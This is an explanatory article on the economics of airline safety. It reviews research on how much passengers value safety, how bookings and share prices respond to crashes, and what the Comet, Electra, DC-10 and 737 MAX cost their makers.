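However, extra safety is worth only a small sum to each passenger, because flying is already so safe. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, which makes a fivefold difference in risk like the one above worth $5.68 a flight. Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, put the risk of death on airlines from rich countries at about 1 in 14 million flights between 2000 and 2007. Halving that risk would be worth about 50 cents to each passenger per flight.

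Fear may raise the amount passengers would pay for safety. When psychologists asked people to rate 30 common risks, commercial aviation scored highest for dread, well above handguns and motorcycles. People assumed a crash would kill them and they could do nothing to prevent it. But even a passenger who valued safety five times as highly would pay only about $2.50 more for an airline with half the risk.

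### What passengers cannot see

Savage's main explanation is that passengers cannot observe how safe an airline is. They can compare fares, schedules and legroom before they buy, but crashes are too rare to reveal much about any one airline. An airline that flies 200,000 flights a year and crashes once in every 2 million flights, on average, has a 61% chance of going five years without a crash. If the rate is one in 10 million, the chance is 90%. A clean record over five years is therefore only weak evidence that an airline is safe.

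*Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reviews a study of 19 new American jet airlines in the 1980s. Their passengers faced a 1 in 870,000 risk of death per flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. But only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, each in a single accident, so someone who avoided all the new airlines because of their average risk would have avoided 16 on which no passenger had died. The new airlines' record on total accidents, most of which kill nobody, was about as good as that of the established ones.

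Other clues to an airline's safety are not much better. Figures on engine shutdowns and pilots' errors are hard to get and interpret. Evidence on whether poor service is a warning sign is mixed. A study of nine major US airlines in the 1990s found no correlation between complaints and safety problems, though the same researchers did find one among 21 regional airlines. Savage adds that even airlines can't predict exactly how much extra training or maintenance will improve safety, because most accidents require several things to go wrong at once.

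If passengers can't recognize a safer airline, they won't pay extra to fly on it, and every airline has a reason to cut its spending on safety. Airlines would still spend something, because crashes are expensive. If a crash costs an airline $300 million in aircraft, compensation and lost business, cutting the risk per flight from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 10 million saves it an average of $120 a flight. It would spend up to that much even if no passenger noticed. But 150 passengers who understood the improvement would together value it at about $850 a flight. If they couldn't recognize it, the airline would not make the improvement at a cost of $400 a flight, even though it would be worth more than that to them.

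An airline that is short of money may be tempted to save on maintenance now and keep charging normal fares, since a crash may be years away. Rose studied 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that when an airline's operating margin rose by five percentage points, its fatal accident rate fell by more than 15% the next year. The link was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines and may not exist for the largest.

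In practice, big airlines seem to be safer than this minimum. Regulation is one likely reason, because it removes the least safe airlines from the market. Savage also thinks passengers can recognize a "notorious" airline even if they can't rank the others, so no airline wants to stand out as dangerous.

Savage names two kinds of route on which passengers can see a difference in safety between flights, or think they can. On some long international routes, airlines from rich countries compete with airlines from poorer ones, whose passengers faced a risk of death of about 1 in 800,000 per flight in Barnett's data. By the formula above, the safer flight would be worth about $17 more. On some American routes, large jets compete with small regional jets, which many people believe are less safe. Studies of fares on these routes could test whether passengers pay for safety, but Savage knew of none.

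### Why airlines keep quiet

Savage gives two reasons why airlines with better safety records than their rivals don't advertise them. They consider it unseemly to compare crash rates, and mentioning crashes may put people off flying altogether. General Motors objected to Ford's safety campaign in 1956 on much the same grounds. Airlines instead hint at safety, for instance by advertising how experienced their mechanics are.

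Trans World Airlines (TWA) came closer than most airlines to advertising an aircraft as safer. In 1972 it began flying the Lockheed L-1011, whose closest competitor was the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. According to *TWA's TriStars* (Proctor, 2014), TWA advertised the L-1011 as "the most advanced airliner in the sky" and said that it could fly itself from takeoff to landing. The L-1011 could also land automatically in worse visibility than the DC-10s of the time could. Nervous passengers could conclude that it was safer, but TWA's slogan was about better technology and did not mention crashes.

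Airlines become even quieter after a crash. Bloxham's *Airlines with DC10s cut their advertising* reported that Thai International and Lufthansa changed their advertisements to show other aircraft in June 1979, when American regulators had grounded the DC-10 after a crash in Chicago. Continental and the French airline UTA withdrew theirs, though they also had fewer seats to sell. After a collision on a Los Angeles runway in 1991, USAir took its commercials off television so that they wouldn't appear next to news of the deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Travelers Seen as Undeterred by Accident*. SkyWest, whose commuter plane was also involved, changed the flight's number.

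In 1980, McDonnell Douglas launched a multimillion-dollar campaign to persuade travelers that the DC-10 was safe. Scherer, in *PR drive to extol DC-10 reliability*, reported that the former astronaut Pete Conrad was its spokesman. The public already associated the DC-10 with danger by then, so the company had less to lose by bringing up safety.

### Bookings after a crash

The best-known study of how crashes affect bookings is Borenstein and Zimmerman's *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988). They used past traffic to predict how many passengers an airline would have carried without the crash, then compared the prediction with actual traffic. Between 1960 and 1977, when the government controlled fares and routes, crashes had almost no effect. For 13 fatal accidents between 1978 and 1985, after deregulation, they estimated that the airline lost a total of 10% to 15%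 of one month's traffic over four months, mostly in the first two.

Over a full year, that is only about 1% of an airline's traffic. Rose describes the estimate as marginally significant at best, so the true effect could be zero or considerably larger.

Estimates of the value of the lost traffic also differ. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put it at about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline, while Rose gives an average of more than $100 million in 1990 dollars. If $100 million was 15% of a month's revenue, the airline must have taken in about $8 billion a year, which only the largest American airlines did at the time. The lower figure therefore seems more accurate for a typical airline.

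Traffic alone can understate the damage from a crash, because an airline can fill its seats by cutting fares. Airlines had little freedom to do this before deregulation, which makes the lack of any effect in those years more convincing. Traffic may also overstate the damage, since an airline that stops advertising after a crash, as USAir did, may lose some customers for that reason alone.

Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly than those in the United States. Savage summarizes a 2003 study by Wong and Yeh of crashes in Taiwan between 1981 and 1999. The airline involved lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for an average of two and a half months. That adds up to about 55% of one month's traffic, roughly four or five times the American loss, although Savage calls the results similar.

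Wong and Yeh also found that traffic on rival airlines fell temporarily by 5%. If the airline that crashed had a fifth of the market, it would lose 4.4% of the market's passengers, and its rivals together would lose another 4%. Nearly half of the total loss would fall on airlines that were not involved in the crash. Airlines therefore have good reason not to draw attention to one another's crashes.

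American rivals seem to have fared better. Borenstein and Zimmerman found a very small, imprecisely estimated fall in their traffic across all the accidents after deregulation. After the eight largest accidents, which each killed at least 100 people, rivals may have gained about 1% of a month's traffic.

In January 2000 an Alaska Airlines jet crashed off California, killing all 88 people on board, and investigators later blamed poor maintenance. *Post-crash airline pricing* (Zotova, 2017) compares the change in Alaska's domestic fares with the change in its competitors' fares over the same period, to exclude anything that affected all fares, such as the price of fuel. Alaska's fares fell relative to its competitors' only in the months right after the crash.

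Southwest Airlines estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine exploded in 2018 and killed a passenger, according to Barnett's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (INFORMS, 2020). This was the first such death in the airline's history. Southwest took in about $22 billion that year, so the loss was about 5% of an average month's revenue.

### How much one crash should change a passenger's mind

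These losses could be small even if passengers care about safety. Rose points out that even a well-run airline has some risk of a crash, so passengers may learn little from one.

Suppose a passenger is 90% sure that an airline crashes on one flight in 10 million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the rate is one in 2 million. A crash is five times as likely at the higher rate, so after hearing of one, the passenger should raise that 10% to about 36%. The risk they expect on their next flight rises by about 1 in 10 million. At $14.2 million per statistical life, a discount of about $1.50 would compensate for the added risk.

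A second crash soon afterward would raise the chance to about 74%. An airline may become notorious this way, but Savage notes that nobody has studied how many crashes it takes or whether other kinds of bad news do more harm.

Rose argues that small losses after a crash fit two opposite explanations. Passengers may not notice differences in safety, or airlines may fear a bad reputation so much that they rarely do anything to deserve one. Passengers soon come back in both cases, so studies of ordinary crashes can't distinguish between them. Small losses therefore don't prove that passengers' reactions are too weak to discipline airlines.

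### ValuJet and Korean Air

Savage found that the new American airlines of the early 1990s were less safe than established ones. ValuJet, a low-fare airline founded in 1993, became notorious after one of its jets caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades on May 11, 1996, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had improperly packed the oxygen generators that started the fire. Under pressure from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ValuJet stopped flying from June until the end of September.

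ValuJet had no flights to sell for more than three months, so its lost traffic is weak evidence of how many passengers would have stayed away by choice. In 1997 it merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name, evidently because management thought the old one was bad for business. The company flew as AirTran until Southwest bought it in 2011, which suggests that many passengers either didn't know about its past or didn't mind.

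Korean Air rebuilt its safety record without changing its name. It had several accidents in the 1980s and 1990s, including a 1997 crash in Guam that killed more than 220 people. In 1999 Delta Air Lines stopped selling seats on Korean Air flights under its own name. Korean Air then hired a former Delta executive to run its flight operations and overhauled its pilot training, and Delta later resumed selling the seats. For more than two decades after the Guam crash, no passenger died in a Korean Air crash.

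Unlike passengers, Delta had experts who could examine Korean Air's training and procedures, so it didn't have to wait years for the crash record to improve. It also controlled many bookings, so its approval was worth a lot to Korean Air.

### Avoiding the DC-10

Passengers who suspect the aircraft model rather than the airline can often avoid it by taking another flight on the same route. After the Chicago crash of May 25, 1979, which killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground, regulators grounded the DC-10 for 37 days. *After the Crash* (Barnett and Lofaso, 1983) used airlines' market shares to test whether passengers avoided the DC-10 after the grounding. If they did, airlines that flew DC-10s on a route should have lost passengers to competitors flying other aircraft.

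Barnett and Lofaso compared market shares on 18 routes in the six months before and after the crash and found no systematic change. They had no data on fares, so airlines might have kept their passengers by charging less. They also could not have detected a small group of passengers determined to avoid the DC-10. According to The Air Current, McDonnell Douglas reported in the summer of 1980 that 5% of the public said they would not fly on a DC-10 and 10% had a "deep concern" about it. If 5% of passengers had switched, market shares on most routes would have changed by only a few points.

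Another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, on July 19, 1989, after an engine failure disabled its controls. Regulators didn't ground the DC-10 this time, so researchers could follow bookings from the first day. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) used reservations from travel agencies in five states to study 14 routes. In the first two weeks, about one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 on those routes chose another flight.

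Eight weeks after the crash, the DC-10's share of bookings was back to within 10% of its earlier level. Airlines don't seem to have cut fares on DC-10 flights to bring passengers back, so hidden discounts are less likely to explain the 1979 result. Passengers may have reacted similarly in the first weeks after the Chicago crash, but the DC-10 was grounded for most of that time.

### The 737 MAX: surveys and seat maps

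Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes in less than five months killed 346 people. In a Bank of America survey that December, only about 20% of Americans who had heard of the problem said they would readily board the aircraft when it returned. Half of the respondents hadn't heard of it. Boeing's surveys found that more than 40% of potential travelers planned to avoid the MAX.

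Barnett doubted that passengers would avoid the Boeing 737 MAX once it returned to service. In 2017, after security officers dragged a passenger off a United Airlines flight, 79% of people who knew about the incident told pollsters they would choose American over United if all else was equal, and 44% said they would pay 30% more and make a stop to avoid United. But United's traffic and profits rose. In a February 2020 INFORMS article, Barnett predicted that the MAX would soon be flying full, reasoning that regulators would let it fly only after experts agreed the fault was fixed, so passengers would regard the crisis as over.

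A master's thesis that Barnett supervised, Zhang (2020), in *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, tested this on two routes while the MAX was still grounded. American Airlines planned to use the aircraft on five of its 12 daily flights from Miami to New York from August 18, 2020. Air Canada planned to use it on two of 12 daily flights from Calgary to Toronto from September 8. Zhang counted the occupied seats on the airlines' online seat maps and compared the days before the planned switch with the days after it:

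| Route and measure | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| American: occupied seats per affected flight | 29.6 | 29.0 |
| American: affected flights' share of the day's seats | 51.4% | 50.1% |
| Air Canada: occupied seats per affected flight | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| Air Canada: affected flights' share of the day's seats | 15% | 21% |

None of the differences Zhang tested was statistically significant. After adjusting for fares, departure times and days of the week, Zhang estimated that a MAX flight on American had 1.7 fewer occupied seats than another flight. This is about 6% of the average number of occupied seats and only weak evidence of avoidance. If 40% of passengers had avoided the MAX, each affected flight would have had about 12 fewer occupied seats.

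The thesis has serious limits. Zhang collected the American data on March 1, more than five months before the flights, and most passengers book later than that. The Air Canada data date from mid-April, when COVID-19 had nearly halted bookings. Seat maps also leave out passengers who haven't chosen a seat, including those with the cheapest tickets. Many who had booked may not have known which aircraft they would be on. American did not return the MAX to its schedule until late December 2020, so nobody flew on it on the dates in the study.

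Barnett was also involved in both the DC-10 studies and the thesis, so they aren't fully independent evidence. His prediction of full flights would be a weak test even if it came true, because airlines' pricing software lowers the fare when a flight sells slowly. Wary passengers could therefore cost an airline money without leaving any seats empty.

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded most MAX 9s for about three weeks. The travel site Kayak said that use of its filter for excluding the MAX rose fifteenfold that month. However, few people had used the filter before, and searching with it did not commit anyone to booking a different flight. Alaska reported that some customers had booked with other airlines, but that its results for February and March were better than it had expected before the accident.

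## What crashes cost the shareholders of airlines and aircraft makers

A crash can cost an airline money even if its passengers soon return, and its share price reflects those costs as well as lost bookings. In event studies of American crashes, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1% to 3%. Aircraft makers' shares usually fell less, unless investors suspected a fault in the aircraft.

### Airlines

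Borenstein and Zimmerman studied share prices as well as bookings. They collected 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985, 62 of them with passengers on board. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) divided 56 accidents into 34 that involved pilot error and 22 in which the airline was not at fault. Rose reports both sets of results. The table adds two more studies. Havelaar summarizes the first, by Chance and Ferris (1987), in a student thesis. *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, cites the second, by Walker and colleagues (2005).

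| Study | Sample | Window | Average change in the airline's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borenstein and Zimmerman | 62 accidents, 1962–85 | First trading day | −1.3% |
| | | First two days | −1.5% |
| Mitchell and Maloney, pilot error | 34 accidents, 1964–87 | First trading day | −1.6% |
| | | First two days | −2.3% |
| Mitchell and Maloney, airline not at fault | 22 accidents, 1964–87 | Same | About half as large, and imprecise |
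| Chance and Ferris | 49 accidents | Day of the crash | −1.2% |
| Walker and colleagues | 138 accidents, 1962–2003 | One trading day after the news | −2.8% |

Share price reactions varied widely around these averages. In the Chance and Ferris sample, the largest fall was 11.4%, but after many crashes the shares did not fall at all.

Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors penalize an airline for a crash only when its pilots made a mistake. Their data are too limited to establish this. Rose points out that a statistical test could not rule out that investors reacted the same way to crashes with and without pilot error.

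The losses were small in dollar terms. Moses and Savage give Borenstein and Zimmerman's average loss as $4.5 million, while Rose gives it as $12 million in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices more than quadrupled between 1962 and 1990, so inflation probably explains most of the difference. The pilot-error crashes that Mitchell and Maloney studied cost shareholders more, between $22 million and $31 million in 1990 dollars.

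### Dividing the loss among its causes

A crash costs an airline money in four main ways: the people and aircraft lost, lawsuits, closer attention from regulators, and lost customers. Insurance covers most of the first two, as Borenstein and Zimmerman note, but an airline cannot insure against losing customers. The fall in its share price therefore mostly reflects costs that investors expect it to bear later.

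One of these later costs is insurance. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that in the five years after a crash that was its fault, an airline paid extra liability premiums totalling about 90% of its annual premium before the crash. These and the higher premiums for insuring its aircraft came to about $10 million in 1990 dollars, or between a third and a half of the loss in share value. Lost business could explain at most the remaining $12 million to $21 million, and some of that may be due to regulation.

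Whether a shareholder loss after a crash is evidence that markets keep airlines safe depends on what caused the loss. Suppose an airline's shares lose $30 million in value, $10 million because of higher insurance premiums, $15 million because of inspections the government orders and $5 million because of lost customers. Only the last $5 million is a penalty from customers. Half of the loss would disappear if the government stopped ordering inspections, so the $30 million could not show that inspections are unnecessary. The premiums also depend partly on the courts, because liability insurance pays for lawsuits.

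Funari (2011), in *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry*, found that an airline's shares did not move significantly when the FAA announced a fine, even one over $1 million. Fines averaged $25,000 between 1990 and 2006, and more than half were under $10,000. For an average airline, ten more lawsuits in a quarter were associated with 0.5 to 1 fewer injuries later. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that lawsuits gave airlines more reason to be careful than fines did. An FAA order to ground or repair aircraft can cost far more than a fine, so regulation as a whole may still matter a great deal.

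### Why shareholders lost less than the airline's revenue

Shareholders lost an average of $4.5 million after a crash, which looks too small given that an average-sized airline lost about $40 million in revenue as bookings fell.

Part of the gap arises because lost revenue overstates lost profit. Suppose carrying fewer passengers saves the airline $10 million on meals, fuel and travel agents' commissions. It then loses $30 million before tax. At the 46% federal tax rate of the early 1980s, its shareholders lose about $16 million, still more than three times the measured fall. Even $10 million is a high estimate of the saving, since a half-empty aircraft needs the same pilots and almost as much fuel. Rose likewise doubts that lower costs can close the gap.

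The two averages also cover different crashes. The $40 million comes from 13 accidents after deregulation, while the $4.5 million includes accidents from the 1960s and 1970s, when prices were lower and crashes hardly affected bookings. But the gap remains after adjusting for inflation. In 1990 dollars, Rose's figures are $12 million for the shares and more than $100 million for revenue.

The most likely explanation is that the estimate of lost bookings is too high. On the same assumptions about costs and tax, a $4.5 million loss to shareholders implies about $11 million of lost revenue. That is 4% of a month's revenue instead of 15%, and 4% is well within the bookings estimate's wide margin of error. Rose also reports that across the 13 accidents, the revenue losses were not correlated with the changes in share value, though they should have been if both measured the damage accurately.

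### Rival airlines

A crash can help a rival airline by sending it customers or hurt it by making people afraid to fly. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated the two effects by measuring how far each rival's market overlapped with that of the airline that crashed. They then fitted an equation of this kind:

rival's abnormal return = a + (b × overlap)

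If a crash makes people afraid to fly, shares in every airline should fall. If passengers switch to other airlines instead, rivals' shares should rise, and the closest competitors should gain most. Both effects can happen at once. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that fear lowers every rival's share price by 1% and switching raises it by 3% multiplied by the rival's overlap with the airline that crashed. A rival with no overlap then loses 1%, one with an overlap of a third breaks even, and one with complete overlap gains 2%. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects.

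This helps explain why, in earlier research, Borenstein and Zimmerman saw no change in rivals' share prices after the eight deadliest crashes in their post-deregulation sample. An average over all rivals can be zero when some gain and others lose.

Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that the more people died in a crash, the more the airline's shares fell. Rivals' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after large disasters. Airlines therefore have a financial interest in preventing one another's worst crashes, but not those with few deaths.

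### Aircraft makers

*Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found that the maker's shares lost an average of $21.3 million in value after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Studies that include crashes of every cause find smaller effects. Chance and Ferris found no effect on makers' shares in 46 accidents, and *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault* (Krieger and Chen, 2015) found a quick fall of almost 0.5%.

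| Study | Sample | Window | Average change in the maker's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalk | 19 accidents, aircraft failure contributed | Five trading days | About −4% |
| Walker and colleagues | 138 accidents, any cause | One trading day after the news | −0.8% |
| Krieger and Chen | Accidents of any cause | Shortly after the accident | Almost −0.5% |

Chalk concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not account for the whole average loss of $21.3 million, so market forces must have played a part. Rose objects that the 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago may distort the average, and that Chalk found no statistically significant losses for Boeing or Lockheed. McDonnell Douglas, the DC-10's maker, lost about $100 million in the first four days after that crash. If both figures are in the same dollars, leaving out the Chicago crash lowers the average for the other 18 accidents to about $17 million.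 The average would still be a loss, but the evidence that it differs from zero would be much weaker.

The DC-10 crash also shows how hard it is to separate customers' reactions from regulators'. McDonnell Douglas's shares fell about 10% in the first four days, then another 10% when the FAA withdrew the DC-10's certificate and grounded the plane. The second fall was a response to regulation, and the first may have been too, because investors could already guess that the FAA would demand costly repairs.

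In an earlier paper on the DC-10, Chalk estimated the company's net loss at 14% to 22% by various dates in July 1979. Karels (1989) tried to reproduce these results and got estimates ranging from a 1% gain to a 21% loss, none statistically significant. It is normal for estimates over long windows to be this unstable. If a share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 2%, its total unexplained movement over 40 trading days has a standard deviation of about 13% (2% × √40), so a 14% fall can easily happen by chance.

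Karels also looked at airlines that flew the DC-10. Their shares showed no clear reaction to the crash itself. When the FAA grounded the aircraft, shares in American Airlines, which had operated the crashed flight, fell 5.3%, and shares in the other DC-10 airlines fell 2.9%. Shares in airlines without DC-10s were unaffected. This pattern fits the cost of idle aircraft better than a loss of reputation.

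The Sioux City crash of 1989 seems to have cost McDonnell Douglas's shareholders nothing, although early reports blamed the DC-10's hydraulic design. The crash happened after the market closed, and the next day the company's shares fell 0.9% while the market fell 0.7%. The shares had already fallen almost 7% on the day of the crash, when the company announced unexpectedly large losses, and a researcher who included that day would have blamed the crash for the fall.

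Engine makers' share prices may fall after a crash even when the makers are not at fault. *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2021) found an average one-day fall of 1.64% after disasters involving aircraft with their engines, whatever the cause. That seems too large to be the expected cost of a crash. General Electric, one of the companies studied, was worth more than $300 billion for much of the 2000s, so a 1.64% fall would have been about $5 billion.

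### Boeing's incidents in 2024

Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025), in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, measured share prices around eight events in the first half of 2024. Seven were incidents on Boeing aircraft, starting with the Alaska Airlines panel blowout, and one was an investigators' report. Nobody died in any of them. The windows start one trading day before each event:

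| Companies | Average over three days | Average over seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.7% | −6.3% |
| Airbus | +2.1% | +3.9% |
| Embraer | +2.5% | +3.6% |
| 28 airlines with the most Boeing-heavy fleets | −1.5% | −2.2% |
| 27 other airlines | +1.2% | +1.6% |

The average for Boeing counts some of the same losses more than once. Three of the events fell on March 7, 8 and 11, so their seven-day windows largely overlap. Treating those three as one event reduces Boeing's average loss from 6.3% to about 5.2%. Other news also affects the results. Embraer's biggest three-day gain, 7.4%, came in a window that included March 4, when American Airlines ordered 90 Embraer jets.

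The reaction to the Alaska blowout is harder to dismiss. Over seven days, Boeing's shares fell 11% more than market movements explain, a loss of roughly $16 billion for a company that had been worth about $150 billion. The FAA had grounded most MAX 9s, and after the two earlier MAX crashes investors had reason to expect more trouble with regulators.

Airlines that depended on Boeing also lost value, while all-Airbus airlines such as Wizz Air and easyJet gained. Passengers avoiding Boeing aircraft could explain this, but so could late deliveries. Ryanair, which Cró and colleagues describe as having an all-Boeing fleet, had to cut its planned flights because Boeing postponed delivery of 30% of the aircraft Ryanair had ordered.

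Collings, Corbet and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of negative reputational contagion on international airlines*, found a similar connection after the MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Bad news that hurt Boeing's shares also hurt those of companies with large MAX orders, especially low-cost airlines and leasing companies. The first crash caught analysts unprepared, and the wider effects became clear only after the second. These airlines bore part of the cost of Boeing's mistakes, which gave them a reason to examine Boeing's safety more closely before ordering.

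### The cost to society

Shareholders bear only a small part of the harm from a crash. Borenstein and Zimmerman estimated that they lost an average of $12 million per crash in 1990 dollars, or about $30 million today. At the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, the deaths alone in a crash that kills 100 people amount to a $1.42 billion loss. The shareholders' loss is about 2% of that, so it gives an airline far less reason to spend on safety than the lives at stake would justify.

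Insurance could narrow this gap if safer airlines paid lower premiums, because they would save money before any crash. But Moses and Savage write that insurers usually base premiums on the record of the whole industry. Mitchell and Maloney found that premiums rose after a crash that was the airline's fault, but the increase was worth only about $25 million in today's prices and is already included in the loss in share value.

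Scheraga and Ornstein (1991), in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubt that even these losses motivate airlines to be safer. They found large movements in airline shares after accidents but attributed them to short-term trading by investors. A 2010 study by Kaplanski and Levy, cited by Akyildirim and colleagues, found that the stock market as a whole lost an average of more than $60 billion after an aviation disaster, while the actual loss was at most $1 billion. Prices began to recover within two days.

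Scheraga and Ornstein probably overstate their case, since higher insurance premiums and groundings cost airlines real money. But a manager who expects the share price to recover within days has little reason to spend more on maintenance to protect it.

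## Aircraft makers after crashes: the Comet, the Electra and the DC-10

An aircraft maker's share price can recover within days of a crash, but the damage to its sales can take years to appear, because airlines order aircraft long before they receive them. The de Havilland Comet, the Lockheed Electra and the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 all had notorious crashes and sold worse than their makers had hoped. Each had other problems that could explain much of the shortfall.

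### How airlines buy aircraft

Boeing and Airbus now build nearly all large airliners, although airlines had half a dozen serious makers to choose from in the 1950s. Airlines order years ahead and pay part of the price in installments before delivery, as BCLP's *PDP Financing in Aviation* describes. TravelDailyNews Asia's *Special report aircraft financing risk and reward* puts these payments at $15 million to $20 million over two or three years for an aircraft with a list price of $75 million.

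According to Clyde & Co's *Aircraft Delivery Delays* (2026), Airbus and Boeing used restrictive contract clauses to avoid liability for late deliveries, so the airlines bore most of the cost. An airline that cancels without a reason the contract allows can lose some of its deposits and must join the back of the other maker's queue. IATA and Oliver Wyman's *Reviving the Commercial Aircraft Supply Chain* describes growing backlogs (aircraft ordered but not yet delivered) and longer waits. King's *Sharing the (order) spoils* (2026) reports that some Asian airlines are keeping old aircraft in service in the meantime.

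Airlines also have to train pilots and mechanics and stock parts for each type of aircraft. Wensveen's *Fleet Planning* names the savings from flying one type as a main reason airlines buy in large numbers. *The Jet Makers*, a history of the American aerospace industry from 1945 to 1972, notes that for early jet operators, an all-Boeing or all-Douglas fleet was cheaper to maintain and supply than a mixed one.

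Suppose an airline has 20 aircraft on order at $75 million each and wants to switch makers after a crash. It would forfeit $100 million in deposits, spend $80 million on training and parts, and pay $120 million more to run its old aircraft while it waits. These figures are made up but plausible. They total $300 million, or $15 million per aircraft, so the other maker would have to cut its price by a fifth to make switching worthwhile.

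A customer that has never flown the type and has none on order avoids most of these costs. If a crash damages a maker's reputation, the maker should therefore lose orders from new customers first, and its deliveries should fall only later.

### The Comet

The Comet entered service in May 1952 with BOAC, Britain's state-owned long-haul airline, more than six years before any American jet airliner. On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped flying Comets while de Havilland modified everything it thought might have caused the crash. Flights resumed on March 23, and Smithsonian magazine's *Comet's Tale* reports that every seat on the first one was full. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British authorities withdrew the Comet's certificate.

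Metal fatigue caused the Elba crash and probably the other one. Each flight stretched the pressurized cabin slightly, and cracks grew from the edges of openings in its skin until the cabin burst. The first fracture in the Elba wreckage was at an opening in the roof for a radio antenna, although popular accounts blame square passenger windows.

De Havilland had tested a Comet cabin through 16,000 simulated flights, but the two Comets that crashed had made only 1,290 and 900. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the difference to an earlier test in which engineers pumped the same cabin to twice its normal pressure, accidentally making the metal around its windows more resistant to fatigue.

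De Havilland thickened the Comet's skin and redesigned its openings. The new version, the Comet 4, entered service in October 1958, four and a half years after the second crash.

Before the 1954 crashes, airlines in Britain, France, India, Japan and several other countries had ordered Comets. Pan American (Pan Am), the leading American international airline, had ordered three of a planned longer-range version. None of the airline orders for the next two versions survived, although some customers switched to the Comet 4. In February 1955, however, a minister told Parliament that BOAC still had 17 Comets on order and was considering raising that to 20 (Hansard, 1955). But the government owned BOAC and badly wanted the Comet to succeed, so this is weak evidence of what other airlines thought.

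De Havilland delivered 76 Comet 4s, fewer than 70 of them to airlines. Boeing built 855 of its 707.

The 707 would probably have outsold the Comet even without the crashes. It carried more than three times as many passengers as the first Comet, and was much bigger than even the enlarged Comet 4. BOAC's Comet 4 entered transatlantic service three weeks before Pan Am's 707, but according to Yesterday's Airlines' *BOAC in the 50s*, the larger American jets quickly overshadowed it. BOAC had agreed to buy 707s in 1956, two years before its first Comet 4 arrived.

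Boeing did not need the crashes to enter the jet market. According to *The Jet Makers*, it committed to a jet prototype in 1952 and rolled it out in May 1954, five weeks after the Naples crash. De Havilland lost four years in which it could have sold jets with almost no competition.

It is hard to know how many Comets de Havilland would have sold in that time. As late as 1954, people in the industry expected an initial market of only about 50 jets. That forecast was far too low, since Pan Am alone ordered 45 American jets in 1955, but those were much larger aircraft. The United States had also objected to exports of a more powerful Comet, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*. If de Havilland had sold another 100 before 1958, its total production would have been about 214, a quarter of Boeing's.

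De Havilland's competitors also learned from the crashes without bearing the losses. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, recalled that people from Boeing and Douglas privately admitted the same thing would have happened to them if it had not happened to de Havilland first.

### The Electra

The Lockheed Electra was a turboprop, an airliner whose jet engines turn propellers. On September 29, 1959, one lost a wing over Texas, killing all 34 people on board. On March 17, 1960, another lost a wing over Indiana, killing 63.

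The FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra* traces both crashes to a wobble in the propellers. A propeller knocked out of line wobbles like a top, and a sound engine mount soon stops the wobble. But a hard landing could break part of the mount without visible damage. The wobble could then match the wing's natural rate of flapping and grow until the wing tore off.

In March 1960 the FAA reduced the Electra's maximum cruising speed in two steps from 324 knots to 225, or about 259 miles per hour, but did not ground the aircraft. Lockheed strengthened the mounts and wings, which took 20 days for each aircraft, and paid the estimated $25 million cost itself. The FAA lifted the limit for modified aircraft about nine months after imposing it. Time reported that test pilots had deliberately weakened an engine mount and put the aircraft into a 418-mile-an-hour dive without causing the fatal vibration.

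Lockheed had 141 orders for the Electra by October 1957, according to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*, although another count gives 129 that December. It had 178 in about September 1959, when Time's *Aviation* reported that it needed 100 to 200 more to break even. The Los Angeles Times' *Dark History Dogs Lockheed Electra Aircraft* gives a lower break-even point of 250. Lockheed stopped production in 1961 after building 170, too few to break even by either estimate.

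Orders therefore fell by only eight from the 1959 total, but Lockheed lost more because no new orders came in. Before the crashes it had been selling about 20 to 30 Electras a year. At that pace, it would have reached 250 in 1962 or 1963.

The Electra would also have had to compete with short-range jets. In December 1960 Eastern Air Lines, which had ordered more Electras than any other airline, ordered 40 of Boeing's new 727 jets. *The Jet Makers* concludes that the Electra failed less because of the crashes than because turboprops could not compete with jets. *Eastern's Electras*, from Yesterday's Airlines, says Lockheed had already decided to end production because of the short-haul jets, but it also describes a massive backlash against the Electra at Eastern.

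The Vickers Vanguard, a large British turboprop that arrived at about the same time, had no such scandal. Vickers still sold only 44, to two airlines, according to the aircraft profile *Vickers Vanguard*. This suggests that a turboprop of this size would have struggled anyway, though the comparison is rough because the Vanguard came out slightly later than the Electra and had a smaller home market.

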